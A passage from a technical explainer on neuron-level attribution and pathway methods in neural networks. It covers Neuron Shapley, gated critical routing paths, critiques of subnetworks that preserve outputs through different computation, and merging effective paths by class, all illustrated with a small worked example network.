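Adding a to the empty coalition raises y by 2. Adding it to b alone leaves y unchanged, and adding it to c alone raises y by 2, for an average of 1. Adding it to b and c together leaves y unchanged. The mean of 2, 1 and 0 is 1, so a gets 1. Neuron b also gets 1 by symmetry, and c gets 1 because it adds 1 to every coalition.

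The Shapley value is the only rule with four properties:

- Completeness: the values add up to V(N) minus the value of the empty coalition.
- Null neurons: a neuron that changes nothing in any coalition gets 0.
- Symmetry: two neurons that are interchangeable in every coalition get the same value.
- Additivity: if the measure is a sum of two measures, each neuron's value is the sum of its values for the two.

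The proof breaks V into simple games, each of which has a fixed value when every neuron in a certain set is intact and 0 otherwise. The example has four such games, with values of 2 for a, 2 for b, 1 for c, and −2 for a and b together, because either of these two neurons adds nothing once the other is intact. The null and symmetry properties force each game's value to be split equally among the neurons it requires. Additivity then requires each neuron's score to be the sum of its shares, so only one set of scores is possible. Neuron a gets 2 from its own game and −1 from the one it shares with b, for a total of 1.

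The result still depends on which neurons count as players. If all six hidden neurons are players in one game, a and b each get 1/3, c and u each get 1/2, s gets 2 and t gets −2/3. The total is 3, but neurons in different layers now share it. t lowers y only when a and b are both intact, so the three split the −2. Conductance and the other layer-by-layer scores instead divide the full 3 units within each layer.

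### Neuron Shapley

A set of n neurons has 2ⁿ coalitions. Three neurons have 8, while the 17,216 filters of the image classifier Inception-v3 have a number with more than 5,000 digits. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) puts the filters of all layers into one game, replaces ablated filters with their mean output, and usually measures performance by accuracy. It combines three methods to make estimating Shapley values feasible.

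The Shapley value of a neuron (here, a filter) is its average effect over all orders in which the neurons could be removed. The basic algorithm estimates this average by sampling orders. It shuffles the filters, removes them one after another, credits each with the drop in accuracy its removal causes, and averages the results over many shuffles.

The algorithm truncates each shuffle once accuracy falls below a threshold, and gives every remaining filter a score of 0 for that shuffle. This avoids more than 90% of the runs, because removing about 10% of Inception's filters at random is enough to break the network.

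Finally, a bandit rule reduces the number of samples needed. It is named after the problem of dividing a limited number of tries among slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's score and continues to sample only filters whose interval contains the 100th-largest score, since the others are already clearly inside or outside the top 100. In a smaller network, SqueezeNet, this took 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling needed, and the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.988.

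The Inception results showed that a network's accuracy can depend heavily on a few filters. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters changed nothing. To find filters for a single class, Ghorbani and Zou set aside the 20% that contributed most to overall accuracy and scored the rest by how many pictures of that class the network recognised. Removing the top 40 made the network much worse at recognising the class but left overall accuracy intact. One of the main filters for "zebra" responded to diagonal stripes, and one for "dumbbell" responded to people with bare arms, who often appear in pictures of dumbbells.

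Ghorbani and Zou also used the scores to repair networks without retraining. A SqueezeNet that classified faces by gender correctly classified only 54.7% of the Black women in a test set balanced by race and gender. Removing the filters with the most negative scores for accuracy on this set raised that figure to 81.9% and overall accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. In another experiment, they looked for the Inception filters that an attacker exploits when making tiny changes to an image to force a wrong answer. Removing 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but also lowered accuracy on clean images from 74% to 67%. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new attack that works.

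Neuron Shapley did better than conductance in all of these comparisons. Removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values reduced Inception's accuracy to chance, while ranking by conductance required removing about twice as many. For the class "carousel", removing the top 20 filters lowered accuracy to 8% when they were ranked by Shapley value and to 40% when they were ranked by conductance. The tests favour Neuron Shapley somewhat, since they measure how much accuracy falls when filters are removed in groups, which is very close to what its scores average.

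Ghorbani and Zou also report similar computing times on a cluster of 100 machines, 21 hours for Neuron Shapley and 19 for conductance. But they computed conductance separately for each filter. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje had published a faster way to compute conductance two years earlier. With that method, scoring a whole layer using Ghorbani and Zou's 100 images and 50 steps would take about 5,000 forward and backward passes, far less work than Neuron Shapley.

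Later research found even greater concentration in language models. According to *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking 3 of the 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model made it collapse completely. The researchers found the same critical neurons whatever text they used. Neurons like these are necessary for every answer, so a high score for one explains little about any particular answer.

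### Contributions to each digit

A single performance measure gives each neuron one number. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) instead calculate a Shapley value for each neuron's effect on each output of the network. They set units to 0 in random orders, as in the Space Invaders study, but record how all the outputs change at each step, which requires no extra runs.

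They applied this to a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and obtained ten contributions for each neuron, one per digit. A neuron can help the network recognise one digit and hinder it with another, which a score for overall accuracy would hide.

The study defined an index of distributed computation to compare digits. The index is high when contributions are spread over many neurons and low when a few neurons dominate. It was highest for 9 and lowest for 1. This fits their shapes, since a 1 is little more than a stroke, while a 9 has a loop and a tail that the network must tell apart from parts of other digits. However, ten classes in one small task are too few to establish a link between visual complexity and distributed processing.

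The sets of neurons that contributed to 4 and to 9 overlapped. These digits look alike, so the network may use the same neurons for the parts they share. But neurons that help with every digit would also create overlap between any pair. Ghorbani and Zou avoided this problem in their class-specific scores by first setting aside the filters that mattered most overall.

How widely a network distributes its computation across neurons can also depend on how it was trained, even when the task is the same. Dixit and colleagues found that regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, concentrated the computation in a few hub neurons.

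They also tested the method on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model in which a router chooses which subnetworks, called "experts", process each word. They scored its 256 experts using 1,000 random removal orders and found some that specialised in particular languages. This took nearly nine days on one graphics processor, or about three seconds for each of 256,000 removals. The experts contain millions of neurons, so scoring those individually would take thousands of times longer. In DCGAN, which generates images, the outputs were pixels, so each filter received a map of its contributions across the image.

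### Coalitions that never occur

Neuron a's Shapley value of 1 is the average of its effect when b is absent (2) and its effect when b is present (0). But a and b compute the same function, so no input activates one without the other, and all of a's credit comes from a state the network never enters. Neuron a's conductance is also 1, but that score comes from inputs between 0 and 0.5, which the network could receive.

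Neuron Shapley removes filters in random order, so a filter's turn is equally likely to come at any point. Inception breaks after losing about a tenth of its filters, so about nine times out of ten the network has already stopped working when a filter's turn comes, and removing that filter has an effect close to 0. The filter's score is therefore mostly its average effect in a network that has lost up to a tenth of its other filters, scaled down by a factor of about ten. This is a reasonable measure of the filter's importance in a damaged network, but it is less informative about how the undamaged network reached a decision.

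Even small interventions can create unnatural states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple case. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the disc's centre, one input puts them at (r, 0) and a second puts them at (0, r). Taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's value from the second input gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Some of these deviations are harmless because later layers are unaffected by them, but others activate pathways that the network does not normally use.

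Critics had already raised this objection to Shapley values for input features. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) notes that training gives no guarantees about how a model behaves on unnatural inputs, and that someone could produce any explanation they wanted by changing its behaviour only on those inputs.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied how often unnatural pathways mislead researchers. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, where Liu and Chen had deliberately excluded the model's genuine mechanism from the search. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are only partly reassuring for Shapley values, because Liu and Chen replaced the model's internal state at one point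 instead of removing hundreds of units, and their check misses unnatural combinations of individually normal activations.

One alternative is to consider only coalitions that occur in use. *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) does this for mixture-of-experts models, where the router's choices show which experts work together. It values a group by how often the router selects it, so it never runs the network with parts removed, but it also never checks how much the group improves the output. Zhang states that the method does not recover the exact Shapley value. Ordinary neurons have no router, and natural inputs may not contain the comparisons needed to separate their effects. In the example, a and b are always active together, so natural coalitions could justify giving the pair 2 units but could not show how to divide them.

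## Searching for a small subnetwork that keeps the prediction

Shapley values average a neuron's effect over many partly disabled networks. Another approach searches for the smallest of these networks that still makes the original prediction, and treats its remaining neurons as the pathway for that input.

Checking every subset of neurons would take far too long. *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2018) turned the search into an optimisation problem solved in 30 steps per image. The paper started a debate about whether a subnetwork with the same output as the full network also does the same computation.

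### Critical data routing paths

The method attaches a gate λ to every channel of an image classifier. The gate is a number that multiplies the channel's activations before the next layer receives them. A gate of 0 removes the channel, a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged and a larger gate amplifies it. The network's weights stay fixed. For a single image, the method looks for the gates that minimise

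−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ + γ Σ |λ|, with every λ ≥ 0

Here pᵢ is the original network's probability for class i, and qᵢ is the gated network's. The first term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the two networks give the same probabilities. It doesn't require the correct label, so the method can explain wrong predictions too. The second term, an L1 penalty, increases in proportion to each gate's size, which pushes unneeded gates to 0. Wang and colleagues rule out negative gates because they would flip the sign of activations and drastically change what later layers receive.

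The procedure for one image is:

1. Run the image through the original network and record the class probabilities.
2. Set every gate to 1.
3. Take one step of gradient descent on the gates, with γ = 0.05, a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9.
4. Clip the gates to between 0 and 10.
5. If the top class is unchanged and the objective is the lowest so far, save the gates.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been 30 gradient steps, then return the saved gates. If the top class changed at every step, return all gates at 1, which means the whole network.

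The channels with gates above 0 are the critical nodes, and together they form the critical data routing path.

The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a gate is proportional to the channel's activations. If those activations are zero across the whole image, only the penalty moves the gate. With these settings, the penalty alone takes 29 steps to bring a gate from 1 to 0. The size of the path therefore depends partly on the number of steps, since a slightly shorter run would leave even unused channels with gates above 0.

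### How small the paths are

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three networks trained on ImageNet. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Channels kept | Top-5 accuracy, full network | Top-5 accuracy, path only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 22.4% | 78.7% | 77.2% |
| VGG-16 | 13.5% | 90.0% | 88.5% |
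| ResNet-50 | 12.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |

Top-1 accuracy could not change (it stayed at 70.79% for VGG-16), because the method discards any gates that change the top class. The small loss in top-5 accuracy is more informative.

Wang and colleagues also repeatedly removed the 2% of channels with the smallest weights or activations until the top class changed, which left about 89% of VGG-16 in place. The gates have an advantage in this comparison because they can amplify the remaining channels to make up for the missing ones.

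They also tested whether the full network needs the critical channels. For each image, they switched off only the 1% of critical channels with the largest gates, which is 0.13% of all channels, or five or six in VGG-16. Top-1 accuracy fell by 33.84 points. Switching off the whole path brought accuracy close to zero. They report no comparison with random channels, but switching off so few at random would probably not cause such a drop, since Ghorbani and Zou removed 20 random filters from Inception without any effect.

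The gates also carry information about the image. When Wang and colleagues grouped pictures of tench by their gates, one group mostly showed the fish from the side and another showed anglers holding it. For 100 classes, crowd workers compared such groupings with ones based on a late layer's activations. They found the gate-based groups more consistent in 52% of comparisons and the activation-based groups in 22%. The gates also helped detect adversarial images, which are altered to fool the network.

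### Same output, different computation

Khakzar and colleagues objected in 2021 that a subnetwork can keep the original network's output without keeping the computation that produced it. Removing an active neuron changes the weighted sums in the next layer. If that neuron was suppressing another through a negative weight, the second neuron may become active. The search may then keep the second neuron because it helps restore the output, even though it was inactive when the network made its original decision.

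To show that the objective allows this, they designed a greedy algorithm that looks for such solutions:

1. Score each neuron by the absolute value of its activation times its gradient.
2. Remove the lowest-scoring neuron whose score is not 0.
3. Recompute the scores and repeat until the subnetwork is small enough.

Ordinary pruning would remove silent neurons first, because their score is 0. This algorithm skips them, and removing other neurons may activate some of them.

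Khakzar and colleagues ran the algorithm on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons it kept had been silent in the original network. Because the algorithm was designed to go wrong, this shows only that bad solutions exist. The result for Wang and colleagues' own method matters more. When its gates started at 1, about 8% of its top neurons had been silent in the original network. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the pathways ended up much further from the originally active neurons, although the objective was the same.

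This is probably because gates of 1 reproduce the original network at the first step, so only the penalty acts on the silent neurons. Random gates change the network before the search begins, and some originally silent neurons may already be active and useful. Much of the path's closeness to the original computation therefore comes from the starting point. Khakzar and colleagues think this is why Wang and colleagues found meaningful paths.

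They also generated images that maximise the response of a network restricted to one pathway. For a photograph of figs, with 2% of the neurons kept, the pathway from random gates produced an image resembling noise, while pathways chosen by the neurons' contributions produced recognisable figs.

### A silent neuron in the example network

Adding one neuron to the example network reproduces the problem. The new neuron, v = ReLU(2 − a), has a weight of +1 to the output, so y = s − t + u + v. At x = 1, neuron a is 2, so v is 0 and y is still 3. Below x = 1, v is active, and at x = 0 both v and y are 2.

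If removed neurons are set to 0, the smallest set that outputs 3 at x = 1 is c, u and v. Removing a raises v from 0 to 2, and c and u supply the remaining 1. This set includes v, the only neuron that was silent in the full network, and leaves out a, b and s, which all took part in producing 2 of the original 3 units. Allowing gates above 1 makes the mismatch worse, because v alone outputs 3 with a gate of 1.5.

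Without v, the smallest set is again c, s, u and either a or b, and the objective ranks the two choices equally.

A stricter definition of "smallest" does not solve these problems. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds of minimal subnetwork, from weakest to strictest:

- Quasi-minimal: there is at least one component whose removal breaks the subnetwork.
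- Locally minimal: removing any single component breaks it.
- Subset-minimal: removing any group of components breaks it.
- Cardinally minimal: no smaller subnetwork works.

Greedily removing components until no single one can be removed guarantees only local minimality, so it can miss a smaller solution that requires removing two components at once. In the example with v, the set a, c, s, u is subset-minimal and fails only the strictest definition, which the smaller set c, u, v meets. An optimiser good enough to find that smaller set would return a worse explanation.

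Hadad and colleagues also use verification software to prove that a subnetwork stays close to the full network over a continuous range of inputs. This improves on testing sampled inputs, because they found that tiny changes to the input could break subnetworks chosen that way. But it does not reveal that v is substituting for another part of the network. For every x from 1 upwards, the full network and the subnetwork of c, u and v both output 2 + x, because the constant 2 from v replaces the difference s − t, which stays at its maximum of 2.

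*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that demanding a small explanation helps when the data leave too many explanations open, but that researchers need more targeted interventions when a network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a case of such ambiguity, in which an exhaustive search of small networks trained on logic functions found many valid explanations for the same behaviour.

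### Ranking by contribution, then cutting

Khakzar and colleagues propose to score all neurons first and then keep those above a cut-off. They use two scores:

- NeuronMCT is the absolute value of activation times gradient.
- NeuronIntGrad is the integrated gradient as the activations rise from 0 to their actual values, computed in 50 steps.

Both scores are multiplied by the activation, so a neuron with zero activation always scores 0. The table gives both scores for the example with v, with each layer moved as a whole for NeuronIntGrad and the slope of a ReLU at 0 set to 0.

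| Neuron | Activation at x = 1 | NeuronMCT | NeuronIntGrad | In the smallest set? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 2 | 0 | −1 | No |
| b | 2 | 0 | 1 | No |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| s | 4 | 4 | 4 | No |
| t | 2 | 2 | −2 | No |
| u | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| v | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The four neurons with the highest NeuronIntGrad scores are s, b, c and u. All four were originally active, and they give an output of 3 when the other neurons are set to 0. Neuron b outranks a because a also suppresses v, which lowers a's score. NeuronMCT does worse because saturation hides the contributions of a and b. Its top four are s, t, c and u, which give an output of only 1 on their own.

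Ranking neurons from different layers together requires comparable scores. Khakzar and colleagues argue that completeness makes NeuronIntGrad scores comparable. But completeness only makes each layer's scores sum to the change in output when the whole layer goes from 0 to its actual activations, and this change can differ between layers. In the example it is 1 for the first layer and 3 for the second, because setting the first layer to 0 lets v become active. A single cut-off is therefore stricter for the first layer.

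The scores exclude silent neurons by definition, so the absence of these neurons from the pathways isn't evidence for the pathways. Khakzar and colleagues justify the definition by saying that an active ReLU neuron detects a feature that is present, while a silent one indicates that the feature is missing. However, a missing feature can also affect the decision. A network might classify an image as "horse" rather than "zebra" partly because its stripe detector stayed silent, and that neuron would get credit only against a baseline at which it is active, such as its mean activation.

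### Local linearity and the pathway gradient

Using the selected pathways to identify important pixels provides independent evidence for them. Khakzar and colleagues freeze every neuron outside the pathway at its original activation, so only the pathway's neurons respond to changes in the image. The output for the original image is unchanged because the frozen neurons still supply their original values.

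They prove that this modified network is exactly linear within some distance of the input. The proof requires ReLU activations and a pathway in which every neuron is active. A cut-off above 0 on either contribution score guarantees that every neuron is active, but a pathway found by pruning may include inactive ones.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network stays linear until some neuron switches on or off. If z is the sum entering a neuron and ∇z is its gradient with respect to the input, the nearest input that would switch the neuron is |z| / ‖∇z‖ away. The smallest of these distances is the radius of the linear region. It is positive because every working neuron has z > 0 and frozen neurons cannot switch.

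The example with v has a kink at x = 1. The slope of y is −1 just below this point, because v is active, and +1 just above it. If v is frozen at 0 and the six active neurons form the pathway, the slope is +1 on both sides. The first neuron to switch is t, with z = 2 and a gradient of 4, so the radius is 2/4 = 0.5.

The theorem is weaker than it may seem, because an ordinary ReLU network is also linear around any input that leaves no neuron exactly at its threshold, and the theorem gives no minimum size for the linear region.

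The pathway gradient is the gradient of the modified network's output with respect to the pixels. Khakzar and colleagues tested it in two main ways. In the first, they removed pixels starting with the least relevant and measured how much the output changed. In the second, they removed the most relevant pixels from every image in the dataset, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. Without retraining, accuracy might fall only because the network was not trained on altered images. The table gives the area under the resulting curves, and lower is better in every column. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small images, and Birdsnap contains photographs of birds.

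| Method | Least relevant first, ImageNet | Retraining, CIFAR-10 | Retraining, Birdsnap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.046 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Gradient times input | 0.043 | 0.723 | 0.242 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronMCT | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronIntGrad | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |

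The pathway gradient clearly beat the same scores applied directly to pixels. Khakzar and colleagues suggest this is because a neuron responds to a group of related pixels, while scoring pixels individually ignores the relations between them. The pathway gradient only matched Grad-CAM, an older method that combines the channel maps of a late layer, though it gives finer detail. It also passed a sanity check, since its maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights.

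These tests support the claim that the selected neurons respond to important parts of the image. They do not show that pruned pathways would do worse, because Khakzar and colleagues did not compute the gradient for those pathways, which they considered senseless to do.

### Learned masks in recent work

Researchers have continued to optimise masks, mostly in language models. According to *CircuitTree* (2026), some methods mask weights, others mask connections between components, and at least one does both. Methods that mask neurons are closest to Wang and colleagues' gates, but they usually fit one mask to many examples of a task. Wang and colleagues fit about 4,000 gates to a single image, which leaves much more room for accidental solutions.

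The best evidence against ranking and cutting comes from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and looked for the neurons and other units needed for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right type of quotation mark. They learned a mask that either leaves each unit on or fixes it at its mean activation, using an objective that combines the task error with the number of units kept. Because an on/off switch has no useful gradient, the optimiser uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Learning the mask produced much smaller subnetworks than ranking by gradient attribution did, at every level of error they tested.

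This is plausible, because a ranking scores each neuron separately, while a mask can account for which other neurons remain. Gao and colleagues also checked that removing the selected units from the full model severely harmed its performance. They argue that unnatural activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. That is probably true of arbitrary changes, but an optimiser searches for the changes that help, as the set c, u and v shows.

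Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, share Khakzar and colleagues' concern, warning that zero and mean ablation can produce subnetworks that compensate for the damage or even use a solution the original model never used. They therefore use resampling, which replaces masked activations with those from a slightly altered prompt that has a different correct answer. On the two-names task with GPT-2, their method removed 74% of the neurons in the first layer of the feedforward blocks and 60% in the second, and the remaining network chose the right name in 96% of prompts.

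Whether a subnetwork "keeps the prediction" depends on the measure, as a comparison in the same paper shows. DiscoGP, a method that uses zero ablation, found a subnetwork that chose the right one of the two names in 93% of prompts but greatly changed the probabilities of the model's possible next words. Its KL divergence from the full model's predictions was 6.69, against 0.47 for Haider and colleagues' subnetwork.

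Resampling removes only what differs between the two prompts, which is why Gao and colleagues prefer mean ablation. It also fails to remove v's influence in the example. If removed neurons take their values from x = 0, keeping only c and u gives an output of 3, because v supplies the 2 it has at x = 0. The search therefore no longer selects v, even though the output still depends on v's value.

Another remedy is to change the objective. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) explains that DiscoGP also requires the rest of the network to perform poorly on its own. In the example, the remaining neurons still output 2 when c, u and v are removed, but output 0 when b, c, s and u are removed. The extra requirement therefore favours the second set, which NeuronIntGrad selected, even though it has one more neuron.

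*Causal Head Gating* (2025) deals with ambiguity by fitting the gates of a language model's attention heads twice, once with a penalty that favours keeping heads and once with one that favours removing them. Heads that stay open both times help with the task, and heads that close both times interfere with it. Heads whose gates follow the penalty count as irrelevant. Comparing the two fits shows where the data don't determine whether to keep a head, but the method could class redundant heads as irrelevant even if the network needs one of them.

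It is also easy to check whether a mask is stable across different starting values. Haider and colleagues repeated their search with five random seeds in a version of Llama with about a billion parameters and found very similar attention heads each time. This is reassuring, but a search can settle on the same artificial solution every time, and Khakzar and colleagues' comparison of gates starting at 1 with random gates is a stricter test than changing the seed.

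A more direct check is to compare which neurons are active before and after an intervention. Grant and colleagues recommend this audit because other interventions can activate silent neurons too. In a small network they worked out by hand, adding the average difference between two classes to an input's activations changed the predicted class. For one of the two inputs, the prediction changed only because the intervention activated a neuron that was silent on every natural input. The audit would detect this neuron. Checking only the size of a change may not be enough, because *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that a learned intervention can activate a dormant pathway while staying within the normal scale of the network's activations. Many language models, including GPT-2, use smooth activation functions whose outputs are rarely exactly 0, so auditing them also requires a threshold for what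 counts as silent.

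## Tracing a decision backwards and merging the traces by class

Fitting gates requires a separate optimisation for every image. Tracing backwards from the predicted class takes less computation, and keeps at each neuron only the inputs that supplied most of that neuron's value. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) introduced this method in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* and called the result an effective path. Because an effective path is a set of neurons and connections, they could merge the paths of many images into one path per class. They concluded that different classes use distinct parts of the network, which they call "path specialization". How well their results support this depends on how much two unrelated paths would overlap by chance.

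### The effective path

The idea comes from path profiling in software engineering. A program consists of blocks of instructions, and only some of them run on a given input. Compilers record which sequences of blocks run most often and use this record to speed up the program. Qiu and colleagues treat neurons as the blocks and the connections between them, which they call synapses, as the links.

The analogy is imperfect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an instruction either affects a result or doesn't, while almost every neuron in a network affects the output to some extent. The method therefore needs a threshold θ, between 0 and 1, to decide which neurons to keep. The procedure for one image is:

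1. Start with the output neuron of the predicted class.
2. Multiply each of its inputs by the connecting weight.
3. Rank the products and keep the fewest inputs whose products add up to at least θ times the neuron's value before its activation function.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every neuron kept in the previous layer, and combine the results.
5. Continue until the first layer.

*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with θ = 0.6 and a neuron whose value is 0.46. The two largest products of activation and weight add up to 0.3, or 65% of 0.46. This is above θ, so the path includes those two inputs. One of them has an activation of only 0.1, but it is included because the method ranks inputs by this product instead of by activation alone.

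In a convolutional layer, each position in a channel counts as a separate neuron, and the trace selects only from the inputs in the patch that the filter covers at that position. The filter uses the same weights at every position, so many synapses share one weight, and Qiu and colleagues record synapses and weights separately. Max pooling passes on the largest value in a patch, so the trace follows that one input. Average pooling works like a convolution with equal weights. If a skip connection feeds a layer's output into two later layers, the trace collects neurons from both.

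Extracting a full path took 1.4 seconds for AlexNet and 68 seconds for ResNet-50, compared with 106 and 406 seconds for fitting gates. Tracing only the last few layers took less than a second in both networks. Qiu and colleagues chose θ = 0.5 because it detected manipulated images about as well as higher values did and took less storage. This practical choice doesn't show that half of a neuron's value is a natural cut-off. At θ = 0.3, the paths were about a tenth of their size at θ = 1.

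### What the trace misses

In the example network at x = 1, the output y is 3, and its weighted inputs are 4 from s, −2 from t and 1 from u. With θ = 0.5, the selected inputs must sum to at least 1.5, and s alone is enough. Neuron s has a value of 4, with 2 each from a and b, so either one provides the required half. If a comes first in the ranking, the path consists of a and s.

Raising θ to 1 adds b, but no value of θ adds u or c. Neuron s contributes 4, which is more than the whole output, so the trace always stops before reaching u. This happens because neuron t lowers the total that the trace must reach, but the trace excludes t because a negative product cannot help to reach a positive total. The path therefore leaves out c, the only first-layer neuron whose removal on its own changes y.

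The path also does not reproduce the output. When all neurons outside the path are set to 0, the network outputs 2 for the path at θ = 0.5 and 4 for the path at θ = 1.

*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies the threshold to whole layers. It scores neurons by layer-wise relevance propagation and keeps the highest-scoring ones in each layer until their total exceeds a share α of the output. In the example, the method still keeps only s in the second layer. But with the basic propagation rule, a, b and c each have a relevance of 1. With α = 0.7, their total must exceed 2.1, so the method keeps all three. The result isn't a connected pathway, because it includes c but not u, the only neuron that c feeds into.

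Zhang and colleagues criticise effective paths for missing negative contributions and for including neurons that have large values on every input. Their tool, NNSlicer, first subtracts each neuron's mean activation over the training data from its activation on the current input. It then works backwards, giving each neuron +1 or −1 for every kept neuron it feeds into, according to the sign of its effect along that route.

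Suppose NNSlicer takes the mean over inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and doesn't discard small contributions. At x = 1, s and u get +1, t gets −1, and c gets +1 through u. Neurons a and b each get +1 through s and −1 through t, which cancel. NNSlicer therefore keeps c and drops a and b, although a and b together account for 2 of the 3 units.

In real networks, traces do include neurons that matter for the prediction. Xie and colleagues traced images through VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, keeping an average of 13% of the neurons per layer. Setting these neurons to 0 changed the predicted class of every image, while setting all the others to 0 changed it for only 1.5% of images.

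Effective paths did worse when Zhang and colleagues used them to shrink a small ResNet to handle only some of the CIFAR-10 classes. Without retraining, the network kept an accuracy of about 80% after they used NNSlicer to choose 55% of its weights to remove, but its accuracy was low when they used effective paths instead. This test is harder because the same reduced network has to work for all images of several classes.

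### Four ways to merge traces

The result of merging depends on the rule. In the example network with θ = 0.9, consider the traces for x = 0.25 and x = 1. At x = 0.25, neuron t is inactive and s supplies 1 of the 1.25 units of output. This is below 90%, so the trace also includes u and c. At x = 1, the trace contains only a, b and s.

| Merging rule | Result | What it hides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Union | a, b, c, s, u | How many inputs use each neuron |
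| Frequency | a, b, s: 100%; c, u: 50% | Which neurons occur together |
| Mean of weighted inputs to y | s: 2.5; t: −1; u: 0.625 | Variation: t contributes 0 at one input and −2 at the other |
| Clustering into two groups | {a, b, c, s, u} and {a, b, s} | Differences within a group, and the choice of two groups |

Qiu and colleagues merge the traces of all correctly classified training images in a class by taking their union. A synapse that appears in one trace in a thousand counts as much as one that appears in every trace, so a few unusual images can enlarge the class's path considerably.

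Images of the same class reuse many neurons. Gan and colleagues found that class paths begin to level off in size after about 100 images and never include the whole network. They also report that a single image's path usually contains less than 5% of the neurons, even at θ = 0.9. If each image used a random 5%, 100 images would cover 99.4% of the network.

Counting how often each neuron appears in a class's traces preserves more information than taking their union, unless a cut-off then discards it. Xie and colleagues keep only neurons that appear in more than a share β of the traces. In an AlexNet trained to read house numbers, switching off a class's merged path changed 99.4% of the predictions for that class when β was 0.6, but only 50.9% when β was 0.9, so the stricter cut-off had removed neurons that many images needed. Sorting each class's traces into seven clusters before merging raised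 the figure from 50.9% to 90.5%, although the paths grew only from 5.7% to 8.0% of neurons.

In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) select one neuron per layer for each image and use how often each neuron appears for a class as that class's profile. Classes with similar meanings tended to have similar profiles. To test the profiles on new images, they built profiles from 80% of the data, protected the most frequent neurons in each layer and switched off random shares of the rest. Accuracy on the remaining 20% of the data held up well. It was highest when they protected five neurons per layer and fell when they protected more, which is unexpected if frequency measures importance.

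Clustering traces before merging them can prevent a profile from mixing two mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) grouped examples from different language tasks by their attributions, then extracted one circuit (a pathway proposed to explain a behaviour) per group. Every group contained examples from only one task. In one mixture of two tasks, each circuit worked well on its own task and hardly at all on the other. Circuits from random groups worked on both tasks, so good performance across a dataset doesn't show that a merged circuit represents a single mechanism.

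Choosing the number of clusters remains difficult. An automatic rule split the smaller datasets too finely, so the researchers set the number themselves when looking for variants of a single task.

Traces for one task can also share a core while differing elsewhere. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a study in which the circuits for individual prompts of the two-names task formed families. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how a language model represents concepts such as toxicity, using 100 prompts per concept. The features that best predicted the concept appeared in the traces 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, while the rest of the trace varied. This comparison is fairly weak because a random feature may rarely be active on any prompt.

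### Do classes use separate paths?

At θ = 0.5, the union over the whole training set contained 13.8% of the synapses in LeNet, a small digit classifier. The figure was 17.2% for VGG-16, 20.5% for AlexNet, 22.2% for ResNet-50 and 41.7% for Inception-v4. ImageNet has over a million training images, so these densities mean that traces from all classes keep including the same minority of synapses.

Qiu and colleagues then compared LeNet's class paths by Jaccard similarity, the number of synapses in both paths divided by the number in at least one. The average was about 0.5. Digit 1 was the most distinctive, with an average similarity of 0.35, while 5 and 8 were the most similar, at 0.6. The researchers think this reflects the digits' shapes. In CIFAR-100, whose classes belong to broader groups such as flowers, classes from the same group had more similar paths than classes from different groups.

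They interpret a similarity of 0.5 as meaning that two classes have half their paths in common, but it means that the shared synapses are half of all the synapses in the two paths combined. If two paths are equally large and have a similarity of J, each shares 2J/(1 + J) of its synapses with the other, which is two thirds at J = 0.5.

Differences in size also lower the similarity. If one path lies entirely inside another twice its size, their similarity is only 0.5. The path for digit 1 may therefore have a low similarity to the others partly because it is small. This would fit Dixit and colleagues' finding that the computation for 1 was the least distributed of any digit.

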